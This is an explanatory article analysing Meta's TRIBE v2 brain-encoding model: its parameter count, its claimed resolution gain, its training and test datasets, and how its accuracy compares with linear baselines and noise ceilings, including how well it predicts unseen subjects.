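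The settings released with the weights differ from the paper in some details. They specify batches of eight windows, the Adam optimiser instead of AdamW, and no early stopping, although the run appears to have kept the weights from its best-scoring epoch. The change of optimiser makes no difference here because AdamW differs from Adam in how it shrinks weights during training, and the settings turn this shrinking off.

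Extracting the embeddings with the frozen networks took 3,072 processor-hours, while training took about 24. The processors were V100s, which date from 2017, so a university laboratory that has the embeddings could repeat the training. Prediction takes even less computing. The developer of the Rust version reports that the trainable part of the model processed a 100-step input in 17 milliseconds on the graphics processor of an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for laptops and small desktop computers.

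### How many parameters does it have?

TRIBE v2 is often described as having a billion parameters, or trainable weights. NeuralPrint's *Documentation*, for a website that offers predictions from the model, gives the number as "approximately 1 billion". The paper gives no total, but the layer sizes allow an estimate.

In each transformer layer, attention has four matrices of 1,152 × 1,152 weights, and the feed-forward step has two of 1,152 × 4,608. Each layer therefore has 12 × 1,152² weights, or about 16 million, and the eight layers have 127 million. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), which estimates the computing costs of several brain models, gives the same number. As the TRIBE v2 paper describes it, a final layer for one person has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 24 million. The final layers for 25 people and the unseen-subject layer have 614 million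 weights in total, almost five times as many as the transformer.

The released model has a step that the paper leaves out. Between the transformer and the final layer, a shared matrix converts the 1,152 numbers to 2,048. Its name in the code, "low-rank head", is misleading. A low-rank layer normally saves weights by first reducing the data to a shorter list, say of 128 numbers. This one makes the list longer, which increases each final layer from 24 million weights to 42 million.

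The extra width may have affected training, but it does not let the model represent anything new. There is no nonlinear function between the shared matrix and the final layer, so the two can be replaced by their product, a single 1,152 × 20,484 matrix, which is the size given in the paper.

These are the resulting estimates, in millions of weights:

| Part | Design in the paper | Released design, in training | Published weights |
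|---|---|---|---|
| Modality layers and position embeddings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformer | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| Shared matrix (1,152 to 2,048) | none | 2 | 2 |
| Final layers | 614 (26 layers) | 1,091 (26 layers) | 42 (1 layer) |
| Total | about 750 | about 1,230 | about 177 |

The published file is 709 megabytes, or 177 million weights at four bytes each, which supports the last column.

The figure of a billion probably comes from the first TRIBE. LatestLY's *Meta's FAIR Brain & AI Team Wins 1st Place in Algonauts 2025* quotes a post in which Meta called that version a "1B parameter model". This fits the model's dimensions. The first TRIBE used 1,024 numbers per modality instead of 384, so its rows had 3,072 numbers, and the same calculation gives its transformer about 906 million weights. The transformer in TRIBE v2 is a seventh of that size.

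By coincidence, TRIBE v2 would also have about a billion weights during training, if Meta used the released design. Almost nine-tenths of them would be in the final layers, and a prediction for one person uses only one of those layers. None of the totals includes the frozen networks, which have more than four billion weights between them and which anyone starting from a raw video also has to run.

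### What Meta published

The published weights contain only one final layer, the one for unseen subjects, and omit the matrices for the 25 participants. Meta says the predictions are for the "average" subject, and the software has no setting to choose a person. Outsiders can therefore test the model on group responses or fine-tune it on new people, but they can't use the download to check the encoding scores that D'Ascoli and colleagues report for the participants in the training data.

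The published weights also cover only the cortex. Predicting responses in the hippocampus, the amygdala and other deep structures requires a second model with its own final layer for 8,802 voxels. Meta released a script to train this model, but not the trained weights. Fernandez offers a substitute in *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)*, trained on one of the four training datasets, in which ten people watched three-second clips. Fernandez warns that it suits short videos and reflects that study's participants. The 29,286 brain locations that NeuralPrint and others quote include the outputs of both models, and Meta's download predicts 20,484 of them.

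## What does the reported 70-fold gain in resolution mean?

Meta says TRIBE v2 offers "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models". The announcement doesn't name the similar models or explain what the company counted, and journalists have interpreted the claim differently. According to The Decoder, TRIBE v2 predicts 70,000 voxels, while the first TRIBE predicted 1,000. heise's *Meta FAIR* also compares TRIBE v2 with the first TRIBE. Neuroscience News' *Meta’s TRIBE AI* reports a gain in spatial resolution over earlier "neural decoding models", although TRIBE v2 is an encoding model.

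The research paper gives much smaller numbers. The first TRIBE predicted 1,000 values per brain map (for parcels, not voxels), and the comparison works out as follows:

| Output of TRIBE v2 | Locations | Ratio to the first TRIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex only, as in the published weights | 20,484 | 20 |
| Cortex and deep structures | 29,286 | 29 |
| Figure in The Decoder | 70,000 | 70 |

Even the ratio of 29 overstates the gain in resolution, because it includes 8,802 locations in deep structures that the first TRIBE didn't cover. Those locations extend the map without making it finer.

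Counting time as well as space gives a 44-fold gain, still short of the reported 70. The first TRIBE produced a map every 1.49 seconds, or 671 values per second. TRIBE v2 produces one map per second, so its two models together predict 29,286 values per second.

It is unclear where the 70,000 figure came from. It doesn't appear in the May version of the paper, and the abstract d'Ascoli and colleagues published in March mentions only "high-resolution" responses. An earlier draft might have used a different set of locations, but The Daily Pac's *Meta Releases TRIBE v2* (2026), a repost of an article from the launch month, already gives 20,484 and 8,802. Meta's README for the weights lists an output of about 20,000 vertices.

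Two calculations come close to 70,000. The template brain that many fMRI researchers use has a volume of about 1.8 litres, enough for nearly 70,000 voxels three millimetres wide. Splitting each of the 8,802 deep voxels, which are two millimetres wide, into one-millimetre cubes would give 70,416. Either calculation may be the source of the figure, or neither may be. The published model doesn't have 70,000 outputs.

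### The same scans with less averaging

Meta's announcement describes the first TRIBE's training data as "low-resolution fMRI recordings of four individuals". Those individuals were the four Courtois NeuroMod participants, who also supplied more than half of the training data for TRIBE v2. The difference in resolution comes mainly from how the recordings were processed after the scan.

The first TRIBE used data in which the organisers of the Algonauts competition had averaged the voxels within each of the 1,000 parcels of the Schaefer atlas. The atlas groups neighbouring bits of cortex whose signals fluctuate together when people rest in a scanner. TRIBE v2 skips this averaging. Its three additional training datasets were recorded at 3 tesla, the same scanner field strength as the original data, and the study's only 7-tesla dataset was used for testing.

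In place of the parcels, TRIBE v2 uses the vertices of fsaverage5. To build this mesh, software starts with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and divides every triangle into four. After five rounds it has

10 × 4⁵ + 2 = 10,242 vertices

for each hemisphere, or 20,484 for both. About 1,800 of them lie on the medial wall, where the mesh closes over the connection between the hemispheres and there is no cortex to measure.

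A sixth round of division gives the next mesh, fsaverage6, which has 81,924 vertices. If TRIBE v2 had used that mesh, it would have had 82 times as many outputs as the first TRIBE, from the same scans. The number of outputs is therefore a poor measure of resolution unless the recordings contain detail at the same scale.

### From a volume to a surface

To transfer the signal from voxels to the mesh, d'Ascoli and colleagues start with scans that software has already warped to fit a template brain. The datasets use three different templates, so the researchers locate the fsaverage5 mesh in each. Each vertex then gets the signal from the ball of three-millimetre radius around it.

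This procedure blurs the signal in two ways. First, the mesh follows the template's folds, which warping aligns only roughly with those of the person in the scanner, so a ball that should sit in the cortex may partly miss it. Second, the cortex is only about two to four millimetres thick, so a ball six millimetres wide sticks out on both sides. It can pick up signal from the tissue below, the fluid above or the opposite wall of a narrow fold. Two vertices far apart along the cortical sheet can then share some signal.

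Neighbouring vertices share much more. If the cortex has an area of 2,000 square centimetres, each vertex accounts for about 10 square millimetres, and neighbours are about 3.1 millimetres apart. Two balls of radius r with their centres a distance d apart have this fraction of their volume in common:

1 − 3d / (4r) + d³ / (16r³)

With r = 3 and d = 3.1, the result is 0.29, so neighbouring vertices on fsaverage5 draw about 29% of their signal from the same tissue. On fsaverage6, the overlap would be about 62%. These figures are rough because the spacing varies across the mesh, but the overlap means that 20,484 vertices are not 20,484 independent measurements. The scans are also blurred before this step, because a voxel's signal reflects blood vessels that also serve the surrounding tissue.

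### How much finer are the maps?

Resolution usually refers to the distance between points, not their number. On a surface, about 20.5 times as many points makes a map about 4.5 times finer in each direction, because √20.5 ≈ 4.5. Using the same estimate of the cortex's area, the average parcel in the first TRIBE was about 14 millimetres across, while the vertices in TRIBE v2 are 3.1 millimetres apart. Even a true 70-fold increase in points would make the map only 8.4 times finer.

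The final layer sets another limit. It builds every predicted map by adding up 1,152 fixed brain maps, each multiplied by one number from the latent vector, and only those numbers change from one second to the next. The fixed maps can contain fine detail, such as a sharp border between two regions, but the vertices can't all vary independently. In principle, the predicted values at 1,152 well-chosen vertices would be enough to work out the rest.

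The first TRIBE had 3,072 numbers at this point and only 1,000 parcels to predict, so its final layer allowed every parcel to vary independently. The maximum number of independent patterns therefore rose by 15%, from 1,000 to 1,152 in TRIBE v2. When d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tune TRIBE v2 on new people, they reduce this maximum to 128 to save memory. This may barely affect the predictions, since activity in different parts of the brain tends to rise and fall together, but it makes the number of outputs even less informative about resolution.

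Experiments are needed to show whether the model predicts real differences between neighbouring vertices. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested which vertices the model predicts better than chance, but a model that gave every vertex in a parcel the same value could pass this test throughout the parcel if its vertices shared enough of their signal. For the numerical comparison with classic experiments, the researchers averaged the vertices within each of 360 parcels. These parcels contain about 57 vertices each and are larger than those in the first TRIBE.

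A more direct test would subtract each parcel's average from both the prediction and the recording, then correlate what remains. A positive correlation would show that the model captures detail within parcels. The paper doesn't report this test.

### What the deep locations include

The 8,802 deep locations remain voxels because structures such as the thalamus are lumps of tissue, not sheets. D'Ascoli and colleagues selected them with the Harvard-Oxford atlas, which marks where each structure usually lies in a template brain. They used eight regions: the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, accumbens and lateral ventricles.

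The lateral ventricles are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons, so some of the 8,802 outputs don't represent brain activity. A predictable signal there could come from neighbouring tissue or fluid movement. D'Ascoli and colleagues nevertheless include parts of the ventricles in their discussion of where the brain combines information from text and audio.

The list also leaves out the brainstem and the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Calling TRIBE v2 a model of the whole brain is therefore inaccurate, even for the version that includes the deep structures.

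### Which models count as similar?

Encoding models that predict individual voxels existed long before TRIBE v2. In 2016, Huth and colleagues fitted a separate model to every voxel in the cortex of seven people who had listened to stories. LeBel and colleagues later released, specifically for voxel-level models, brain recordings of people listening to podcasts, and those recordings are part of TRIBE v2's training data. A 3-tesla scan has about 100,000 voxels per brain, so a voxel-level model can have more outputs for one person than TRIBE v2 does.

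These models usually have to be retrained for each person. The universal encoder that Beliy and colleagues introduced in 2024 avoids this while still working at the level of voxels. Because it learns what each voxel responds to, different people's voxels don't have to line up, and it can combine 3-tesla and 7-tesla recordings without first putting them on a common mesh. Unlike TRIBE v2, it handles only images.

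TRIBE v2 has a higher resolution than the first TRIBE and the other entries in the 2025 Algonauts competition, which all had to predict the same 1,000 parcels. That is a substantial advance among models that take video, sound and text together. The gain doesn't hold for encoding models in general, because some already predicted voxels, and switching those to fsaverage5 could lose detail.

### What the finer maps make possible

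Suppose a face-selective region is a circle 10 millimetres across, its response to a face is 1, and the surrounding cortex doesn't respond. The region covers 79 square millimetres, while an average parcel in the first TRIBE covers 200. If the region lies entirely inside one parcel, the parcel's average response is 0.39. If it straddles the border between two parcels, each may have an average response of only 0.2. In either case, the parcel averages don't show where the region begins or ends. On fsaverage5, the region covers about eight vertices, which is enough to show its position and approximate size.

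The finer resolution makes it possible to look for small areas that respond to faces or places, as d'Ascoli and colleagues do in their simulated experiments. Researchers can also choose their own regions after the model has made its predictions. According to its documentation, Brain Encoding Response Generator, for example, lets users select from an atlas with 180 regions in each hemisphere. With the first TRIBE, researchers could not isolate a region that crossed the borders of the Schaefer parcels.

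Finer output could also capture differences between people. If a region lies five millimetres further forward in one person than in another, both regions may fall within the same parcel but will cover different vertices. The personal final layers can represent this shift, but the published layer is for the average person. Averaging over people whose regions don't quite line up tends to produce a wider, fainter patch, so the finer mesh can't show where the region is in any particular brain.

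### Resolution in time

TRIBE v2 predicts one map per second, compared with one every 1.49 seconds for the first TRIBE. This is mostly a change of format. The scanner recorded each Courtois participant's brain only once every 1.49 seconds. D'Ascoli and colleagues drew straight lines between these measurements and read off a value for every second, which put all the datasets on the same timescale but added no new information about the brain.

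The slow blood response also limits the detail, and the Brain Encoding Response Generator documentation warns users not to match each predicted map to a single second of the stimulus.

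## How accurate are the predictions, and what does the transformer add?

The accuracy of TRIBE v2's maps depends on whose brain it predicts and on what that person is watching or hearing. Banville and colleagues, the team behind the model, assembled eight existing fMRI datasets, trained on four of them and kept the other four for testing:

| Dataset | Use | What people did | People | Hours of fMRI |
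|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | Watched *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 |
| LeBel | Training | Listened to podcast stories | 8 | 85.8 |
| BOLD Moments | Training | Watched three-second clips | 10 | 61.9 |
| Wen | Training | Watched silent videos | 3 | 35.2 |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | Listened to the book | 112 | 180.2 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Testing | Watched film clips | 176 | 178.7 |
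| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | Watched one of ten films | 86 | 160.6 |
| Narratives | Testing | Listened to stories | 321 | 146.6 |

The training sets contain 451.6 hours of scans from 25 people, an average of 18 hours each. The test sets contain 666.1 hours from 695 people, an average of just under one hour each. The researchers trained on the long recordings because earlier work had found that they produce better models. They tested on the large groups because a reliable group response requires many people.

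Press reports of 720 training participants count the training and test groups together, and heise also combines their hours, reporting over 1,115 hours of training material. The confusion probably comes from Meta's announcement, which describes "a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers". Meta used about 60% of the hours in that dataset only for testing.

The training material is also less varied than it looks. The paper lists 100.7 hours of training video, including 33.2 from BOLD Moments, but that dataset contains only 55 minutes of footage, in 1,102 three-second clips. Each of the ten participants saw 1,000 of the clips three times and the other 102 ten times, or 3.35 hours per person, so the 33.2-hour figure seems to count every showing to every participant. Without the repeats, there are about 69 hours of video, 94% of it from *Friends* and the four Courtois films.

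A second possible problem with BOLD Moments is that TRIBE v2 received soundtracks its ten participants never heard. Banville and colleagues describe the clips as having sound and list audio among the inputs. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings and states that the participants watched in silence. If so, the participants' personal final layers could learn to discount the sound, but the unseen-subject layer had no information about which recordings were affected.

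### Scores for the people in the training data

Banville and colleagues tested the model on the 25 people whose brain responses it was trained on, using films and stories that were not in the training data. If a dataset already had a training and test split, they kept it. Otherwise they set aside a random tenth of the films, stories or podcasts for testing.

The predictions are most accurate in the brain regions one would expect for each stimulus. For podcasts, the scores peak in the temporal lobes, which contain the auditory cortex and much of the language network. For the silent videos and the three-second clips, they peak in the visual cortex. *Friends* and the Courtois films produce both peaks, and the predictions are better than chance across most of the cortex.

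Scores in the deep structures are a third to a half of those in the cortex, and they vary less from place to place. The model explains roughly a ninth to a quarter as much of the signal's variance in the deep structures as in the cortex. Some of the difference probably comes from the recordings, because scanners pick up a weaker signal from the middle of the head.

The test for better-than-chance prediction is easy to pass. fMRI measurements taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the researchers kept only one per minute for this test and compared the resulting correlations with those between pairs of random signals. A tenth of one Courtois participant's recordings leaves about 400 measurements. With that many, a correlation of about 0.08 passes at the usual 5% level, before any correction for testing thousands of vertices. A vertex can therefore count as predicted when the model explains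 less than 1% of its variance.

The TRIBE v2 paper shows the scores as maps and charts and doesn't give an overall average in the text. An outside study, *State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared several models on recordings of the four Courtois participants watching season 6 of *Friends* and four films. TRIBE v2 explained 4.2% of the variance, and MIRAGE, a newer model that normally takes its embeddings from a single multimodal network, explained 8.8%. TRIBE v2 was at a disadvantage because it used the layer for an average person, the only one Meta has published, while MIRAGE was designed with a separate final layer for each participant. But Meta's training data included most of these episodes and films, which may have helped TRIBE v2.

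### Why removing slow drifts lowers the scores

The model had learned to predict the slow drifts that Banville and colleagues removed from the recordings. These drifts were strongest in the LeBel and Wen data. Such drifts can come from changes in the scanner hardware or slow head movements.

TRIBE v2 has no access to the scan, but it may be able to estimate from its inputs how far a recording has progressed. In a podcast, for example, each text embedding depends on up to 1,024 earlier words, and fewer are available near the beginning. If the signal usually falls during a session, a model that can estimate the time can also predict that fall.

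Even a modest drift can raise the score a lot. Suppose drift makes up 20% of the variance at a vertex that doesn't respond to the story. A model that predicts only the drift, and predicts it perfectly, scores √0.2 ≈ 0.45 there. At a second vertex with the same drift, the model also explains 4% of the remaining variance and scores √(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.48. Judging by these scores alone, the two vertices look almost equally responsive to the story. Once the researchers remove the drift, the first vertex scores 0 and the second scores 0.2.

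This correction also removes any real response that builds up steadily over a session, such as growing fatigue. It makes the scores of TRIBE v2 hard to compare with those of the first TRIBE, which was trained on the Algonauts data without this correction.

### The Algonauts result

The first TRIBE has the best-documented scores. In the Algonauts 2025 competition, 263 teams predicted responses in 1,000 brain parcels for each of the four Courtois participants. They could train their models on six seasons of *Friends* and four films. The first phase tested the models on season 7 of *Friends*. The second phase, which decided the winner, tested them on six productions of other kinds. d'Ascoli and colleagues won with an average score of 0.2146. The runner-up, *VIBE* (2025), scored 0.2096, and the fifth-placed team scored 0.2055.

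The winning entry did much worse on unfamiliar material than on *Friends*:

| Test material | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2449 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.1924 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1886 |
| Charlie Chaplin film | 0.1686 |
| Average of the six unfamiliar productions | 0.2146 |

The average falls by a third. The silent, black-and-white Chaplin film has the lowest score, as one might expect, but similarity to the training material doesn't explain the whole order. The model predicted responses to *Princess Mononoke* better than responses to *Planet Earth*, even though the training set included *Life*, a BBC nature documentary, and no feature-length cartoon. Participants' scores on the six productions together range from 0.1720 to 0.2381.

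These results are sometimes credited to TRIBE v2. The caption of a table in its own paper says that TRIBE v2 took first place, while the main text correctly attributes the win to "an earlier iteration". The winning entry also wasn't a single model. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of the first TRIBE with different random seeds and settings, then averaged their predictions. For each parcel, they gave version i the weight

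w_i = exp(s_i / 0.3) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.3)

where s_i is its score for that parcel on held-out recordings. These weights are close to equal. A version that scores 0.35 gets only 18% more weight than one that scores 0.30. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from averaging many models, whose errors partly cancel, and not from picking the best ones.

It is uncertain how much the averaging helped. Bui, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *MultiFlow*, retrained a single copy of the first TRIBE and got 0.2670 on season 7 and 0.1705 on the six unfamiliar productions. The 1,000-model average scored 20% higher on *Friends* and 26% higher on the unfamiliar productions. However, they used embeddings from ten source networks, and they suspect that TRIBE's method of combining its inputs works better with fewer. Averaging improved the fourth-placed team's score on unfamiliar material by only about 6%,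 from 0.2054 for one model to 0.2171 for 50. The team's averaged score, which dates from after the competition, is higher than TRIBE's winning score.

Meta released TRIBE v2 as a single model, so its users don't get this benefit.

### How close is the model to the noise ceiling?

To estimate the noise ceiling for the first TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues used two films that each participant had watched twice, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*. For every parcel, they calculated the correlation between the two viewings, ρ_self, and from it the ceiling:

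ρ_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self))

Dividing the model's score by ρ_max gives the normalised correlation, which is 1 for a perfect model. For example, if the two viewings correlate at 0.2, ρ_max is √(2/6) ≈ 0.58, and a model that scores 0.31 has a normalised correlation of 0.54.

The average over all parcels was also 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.1. D'Ascoli and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the model "captures 54% of explainable variance on average". The 0.54 is a correlation, which has to be squared to give a share of variance, so the correct figure is about 29%. The model came closest to the ceiling in the auditory and language areas.

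The formula raises another question. Suppose that each recording is the sum of a response to the film, with variance S, and noise, with variance N. Two viewings then correlate at S / (S + N), which is ρ_self. A perfect prediction of the response would correlate with the recordings as follows:

| Prediction compared with | Highest possible correlation | If ρ_self = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One viewing | √ρ_self | 0.45 |
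| The average of two viewings | √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self)) | 0.58 |

D'Ascoli and colleagues used the ceiling for an average of two viewings, but they don't say that they averaged the viewings before scoring the model. If they scored it on single viewings, their ceiling was too high and the model did better than 29% suggests. With the numbers in the example, the share would be 0.31² / 0.2, or 48%. This is close to the paper's 54%, but for a different reason.

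The TRIBE v2 paper reports no noise ceiling for the 25 training participants. Without one, a low score in a region such as the prefrontal cortex could mean either that the model misses much of the response or that the region has little consistent response to predict.

This kind of noise ceiling also applies only to models that work from the stimulus alone. Brain responses differ between two viewings partly because of the viewer's state at the time, and earlier brain activity contains information about that state. Wei and colleagues built a linear model, Spectator, that receives up to three minutes of a person's recent fMRI along with features of the film. It explained 16.0% of the variance over the following minute, compared with MIRAGE's 8.8%, and 5.5% of the variance in the difference between two viewings of the same film. TRIBE v2 makes the same prediction for both viewings, so it can't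 explain any of that difference.

### The transformer against a linear filter

To measure what the transformer contributes, Banville and colleagues built a version of TRIBE v2 without it. This linear baseline receives the same embeddings from the same three frozen networks and reduces them to 1,152 numbers in the same way. A filter that spans nine time steps then takes the place of the transformer:

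ŷ(t) = W · Σ_k C_k · z(t − 5 − k) + b

Here z is the joined embedding, C_k is the matrix of weights for step k of the filter, W is the final layer and b is a list of constants. The 5 is the usual five-second offset for the blood response. The researchers trained this model the same way as TRIBE v2, but allowed 30 passes through the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly.

TRIBE v2 scored higher on all the datasets, and the difference was far too consistent across participants to be due to chance. The size of the difference is harder to establish. The paper's abstract mentions "several-fold improvements in accuracy", but the only gain that large in the text is for new people with at most an hour of training data each. In that comparison, TRIBE v2 had already trained on the 25 other people, while the linear model started from scratch.

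In the first TRIBE study, the full model scored 0.31 on people it had been trained on. The score fell to 0.23 without the transformer and to 0.29 when the model was trained separately for each participant. The transformer therefore raised the score by about a third, and training on several people together raised it by about 7%.

Neither comparison isolates the value of a nonlinear model. Replacing the transformer with the filter makes the model linear, but it also shortens the input window from 100 seconds to nine steps and stops the model from weighting past moments by their content. Testing a linear filter that covers the full 100 seconds would show how much the longer window matters by itself. The first TRIBE's ablation may have removed even more. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't mention replacing the transformer with a filter. If they didn't use one, the reduced model had almost no way to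 combine different moments, which partly explains the fall to 0.23.

The Algonauts competition offers better evidence on this point, because the fourth-placed entry was entirely linear. The model, described in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.2085, 3% less than TRIBE. It applies a filter over time and then weighted sums, some shared between participants and some specific to each participant. Its embeddings came from five source networks, two of which combine several modalities, so some of the interaction between picture and speech may already have been in the inputs.

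Two members of that team, Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, concluded that "architecture didn't really matter". The top two teams used transformers, the third used recurrent networks and the fourth a linear model, yet their scores were nearly the same. Scotti and Tripathy think that the method of averaging models decided the order. They have an interest in this reading, as they had built the simplest of the leading entries, but later results support it. When Bui and colleagues retrained single copies of three entries on identical embeddings, the linear one came out ahead:

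| Single model | Type | *Friends*, season 7 | Six unfamiliar productions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | Transformer | 0.2670 | 0.1705 |
| VIBE | Transformer | 0.2983 | 0.1968 |
| Torrico Villanueva and colleagues | Linear | 0.3055 | 0.2054 |

TRIBE's last place may again be due to the ten source networks, and it might match or beat the linear model if it used its own inputs. Still, the table shows that a good linear model can match a transformer on this task. The linear baseline that Banville and colleagues used may have been weak, because they trained it without the penalty on large weights that is standard in ridge regression, and linear models can be sensitive to that penalty.

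### When does a more complex model help?

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on three datasets, giving all of them embeddings from the networks that TRIBE v2 uses. Three of the models predicted fMRI from the stimulus alone: ridge regression, TRIBE v2 and MIRAGE. The other five also received the person's latest fMRI measurements. All eight had to predict the responses of people who were not in the training data, but they had already been trained on nearly all the films.

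Among the models that used only the stimulus, how much complexity improved accuracy depended on the dataset. On the HCP recordings, MIRAGE and ridge regression differed by about 1%, even though MIRAGE had 1.1 billion weights and ridge regression had 11 million. On BOLD Moments and the Algonauts data, MIRAGE was clearly more accurate.

The amount of footage may explain the tie. The HCP films last 49 minutes, or about 3,000 seconds, and the embeddings have 11,008 numbers for each second. That is enough for even a linear model to come close to memorising the average response to every moment, which would give a good score because the new people watched the same films. The 63 hours of Algonauts footage are too much for a linear model of this size to memorise, and the nonlinear model was ahead there. BOLD Moments has only five minutes of footage, but the ridge model was at a disadvantage because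 it used a single delay for the blood response. A new clip started every four seconds, so the responses to neighbouring clips overlapped.

For TRIBE v2 itself, Zhao and colleagues also report how well the predictions reproduce the relationships between regions. They calculated the correlation between every pair of parcels, once in the predicted signals and once in the measured ones, and then compared the two patterns. A value of 1 means that they match perfectly:

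| Dataset | People | Weights in TRIBE v2 | Match for TRIBE v2 | Match for ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 154 | 357 million | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| BOLD Moments | 10 | 154 million | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Algonauts | 4 | 143 million | 0.63 | 0.60 |

TRIBE v2 is ahead only on the Algonauts data, which have by far the most footage, and it does very badly on BOLD Moments. A model can do well on this measure and poorly on accuracy over time, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 from scratch on each dataset, so their results concern its design and not the model that Meta trained on 25 people. The results suggest that the design needs a lot of varied material to perform well.

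The quality of the embeddings also affected accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues replaced raw pixels with embeddings from V-JEPA 2, the score on the HCP films rose by 35% for ridge regression and by 13% for TRIBE v2. TRIBE v2 apparently depends less on the embeddings than a linear model does, because its transformer can extract some useful features from pixels itself.

Once a model also receives recent fMRI, added complexity no longer helps. A linear model with 19 million weights generally outperformed the four nonlinear models it was compared with, including two with the same number of weights. One likely reason is that the blood response is slow and smooths out fast changes in neural activity. The next few seconds of signal therefore largely continue the last few, and a weighted sum can capture that. Zhao and colleagues ran a simulation in which they passed the same neural activity through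 blood responses that peaked after 2, 6 or 10 seconds. The linear predictions generally stayed accurate for longer when the response was slower.

TRIBE v2 receives no fMRI as input, which is the setting where nonlinear models are most likely to outperform linear ones. The linear model would be better for predicting the next few seconds of a person's brain activity from the fMRI recorded so far.

### What more data would bring

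Banville and colleagues also trained TRIBE v2 on varying amounts of the Courtois recordings. The score rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours per participant and showed no sign of levelling off. In symbols,

score ≈ a + b · log₂(hours)

where b is the gain from each doubling of the data. If b were 0.02, for example, going from 30 to 60 hours per person would add 0.02, and so would going from 60 to 120. Adding 0.06 to the score at 60 hours would take 480 hours per person. The Courtois participants, with about 67 hours each, already spent far longer in the scanner than almost any other volunteers.

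Scotti and Tripathy described a similar curve for the first TRIBE as "sub-linear and plateauing". The two descriptions are compatible, because a logarithmic curve is straight when each step along the axis doubles the hours of data and flattens when each step adds the same number of hours. Banville and colleagues liken their curve to the power laws of large language models, but under a power law, each doubling of the data removes a fixed share of the remaining reducible error. A logarithmic curve instead raises accuracy by a fixed amount with each doubling, so it would eventually pass the noise ceiling, which is impossible. The gain per doubling must therefore shrink at some point, but the data don't show where.

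The curve also shows only the effect of recording more of the same four people, mostly while they watch *Friends*. It doesn't show how much the model would gain from new participants or other kinds of film. The first TRIBE's ablation gives a hint about the effect of adding participants. Training on all four instead of one gave the model about four times as many recordings and raised the score by 0.02. But the four had watched almost the same material, so the extra recordings contained few new scenes. The first TRIBE's score fell by a third on unfamiliar productions, so more varied films may improve the model more than further seasons of *Friends* would, but Banville and colleagues did not test this.

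## Can it predict the brains of people it has never seen?

TRIBE v2 can predict a new person's brain responses in two ways. The unseen-subject layer needs no recordings of the person, but it gives everyone the same prediction. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a short recording of the person's brain activity. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested both methods on the 695 people whose recordings they had kept out of training.

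### Predicting the group response

The researchers tested the unseen-subject layer by correlating its prediction for each film or story with the group response. For comparison, they correlated each participant's recording with the average of the other participants' recordings.

On the film clips from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), which used a 7-tesla scanner, the model's correlation with the group response was close to 0.4, about twice the median participant's. The model also did better than most participants on the Narratives, Little Prince and Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database recordings, but the paper shows those scores only in charts. The Decoder reports that the model often matched the typical response "better than any single person's scan", a stronger claim than that of the researchers, who say it did better than most participants.

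*RABBiT* independently tested Meta's published weights on several of the Narratives stories, and the scores over the whole cortex fell within the range that d'Ascoli and colleagues had reported. The study also found that a model doesn't need to be as large as TRIBE v2 for this task. Its own model, also called RABBiT, has only 12.9 million trainable weights and learned from six people watching *Friends*, yet it predicted the group response to speech better than TRIBE v2 in the auditory cortex and the temporal lobe. The two models did about equally well in the frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 did better in one region, around the precuneus.

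### Why a prediction can beat a real scan

A single scan is mostly noise, so it correlates weakly with the group response. Suppose that at one point on the cortex, each recording is the sum of a response all viewers share, with a variance of 1, and noise that differs from person to person, with a variance of 24. Averaging over a very large group cancels the noise and leaves the shared response. That response makes up 1/25, or 4%, of a single recording's variance, so the recording correlates with the group response at √0.04 = 0.2.

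A model's prediction contains no scanner noise. It only has to account for 4% of the variance in the group response to match the real scan. A prediction that correlates with the group response at 0.4 has twice the scan's correlation, but it still accounts for only 16% of the variance.

Averaging a few scans would be enough to overtake the model. The average of n people's recordings correlates with the shared response at

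√(n / (n + 24))

which is 0.38 for four people and 0.42 for five. In this example, the model's prediction is therefore worth between four and five real scans.

Real groups are finite, so some noise remains in the group response and lowers every score. With the same numbers as before, the scores depend on the size of the group as follows:

| People in the group average | Perfect prediction | Prediction worth 0.4 | One person's scan |
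|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 175 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first three sizes roughly match those of the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (86 people spread over ten films), a typical Narratives story and the HCP clips. Even if TRIBE v2 predicted all three equally well, it would score highest on the HCP clips. The 0.4 therefore comes from the most favourable conditions, and a lower score elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are worse.

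Other encoding models also outscore real people. In the primary auditory cortex, RABBiT reached a correlation of about 0.55 with the group response, compared with about 0.27 between one listener and the rest. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, warn against treating the correlation between one person and the others as a noise ceiling. Their own model would have scored 179% of that ceiling for the four Courtois participants.

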